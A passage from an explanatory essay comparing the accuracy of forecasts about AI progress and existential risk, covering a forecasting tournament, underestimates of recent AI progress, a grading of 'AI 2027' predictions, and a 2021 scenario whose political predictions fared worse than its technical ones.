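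One surprise proves little, since a calibrated forecaster who makes 43 predictions at 2.3% should expect about one of them to come true. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that the experts and the other group performed about equally well overall on 38 questions about various risks that had resolved by mid-2025.

Recent forecasts of AI progress have mostly been too low. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the public underestimated it most, but AI experts did too, as did Todd, whom critics had accused of believing company hype. The leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Developments they expected within six months usually took six to 18 months.

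The boldest forecasts overestimated the pace of progress. In *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress had moved at about 65% of the pace predicted in "AI 2027", a scenario they had helped write. In July, with more data, they raised their estimate to about 75%. At that rate, something the scenario put a year away would take 16 months.

Believers have done much worse at predicting events outside technology. In 2021 Daniel Kokotajlo wrote a scenario for the years up to 2026. *Forecasting alpha is running out* (Nardo, 2026) reports that the scenario's technical predictions held up, while most of those about politics, international relations and culture did not. There is therefore much less reason to trust believers about what governments, companies and voters will do with next year's models than about what those models will be able to do.
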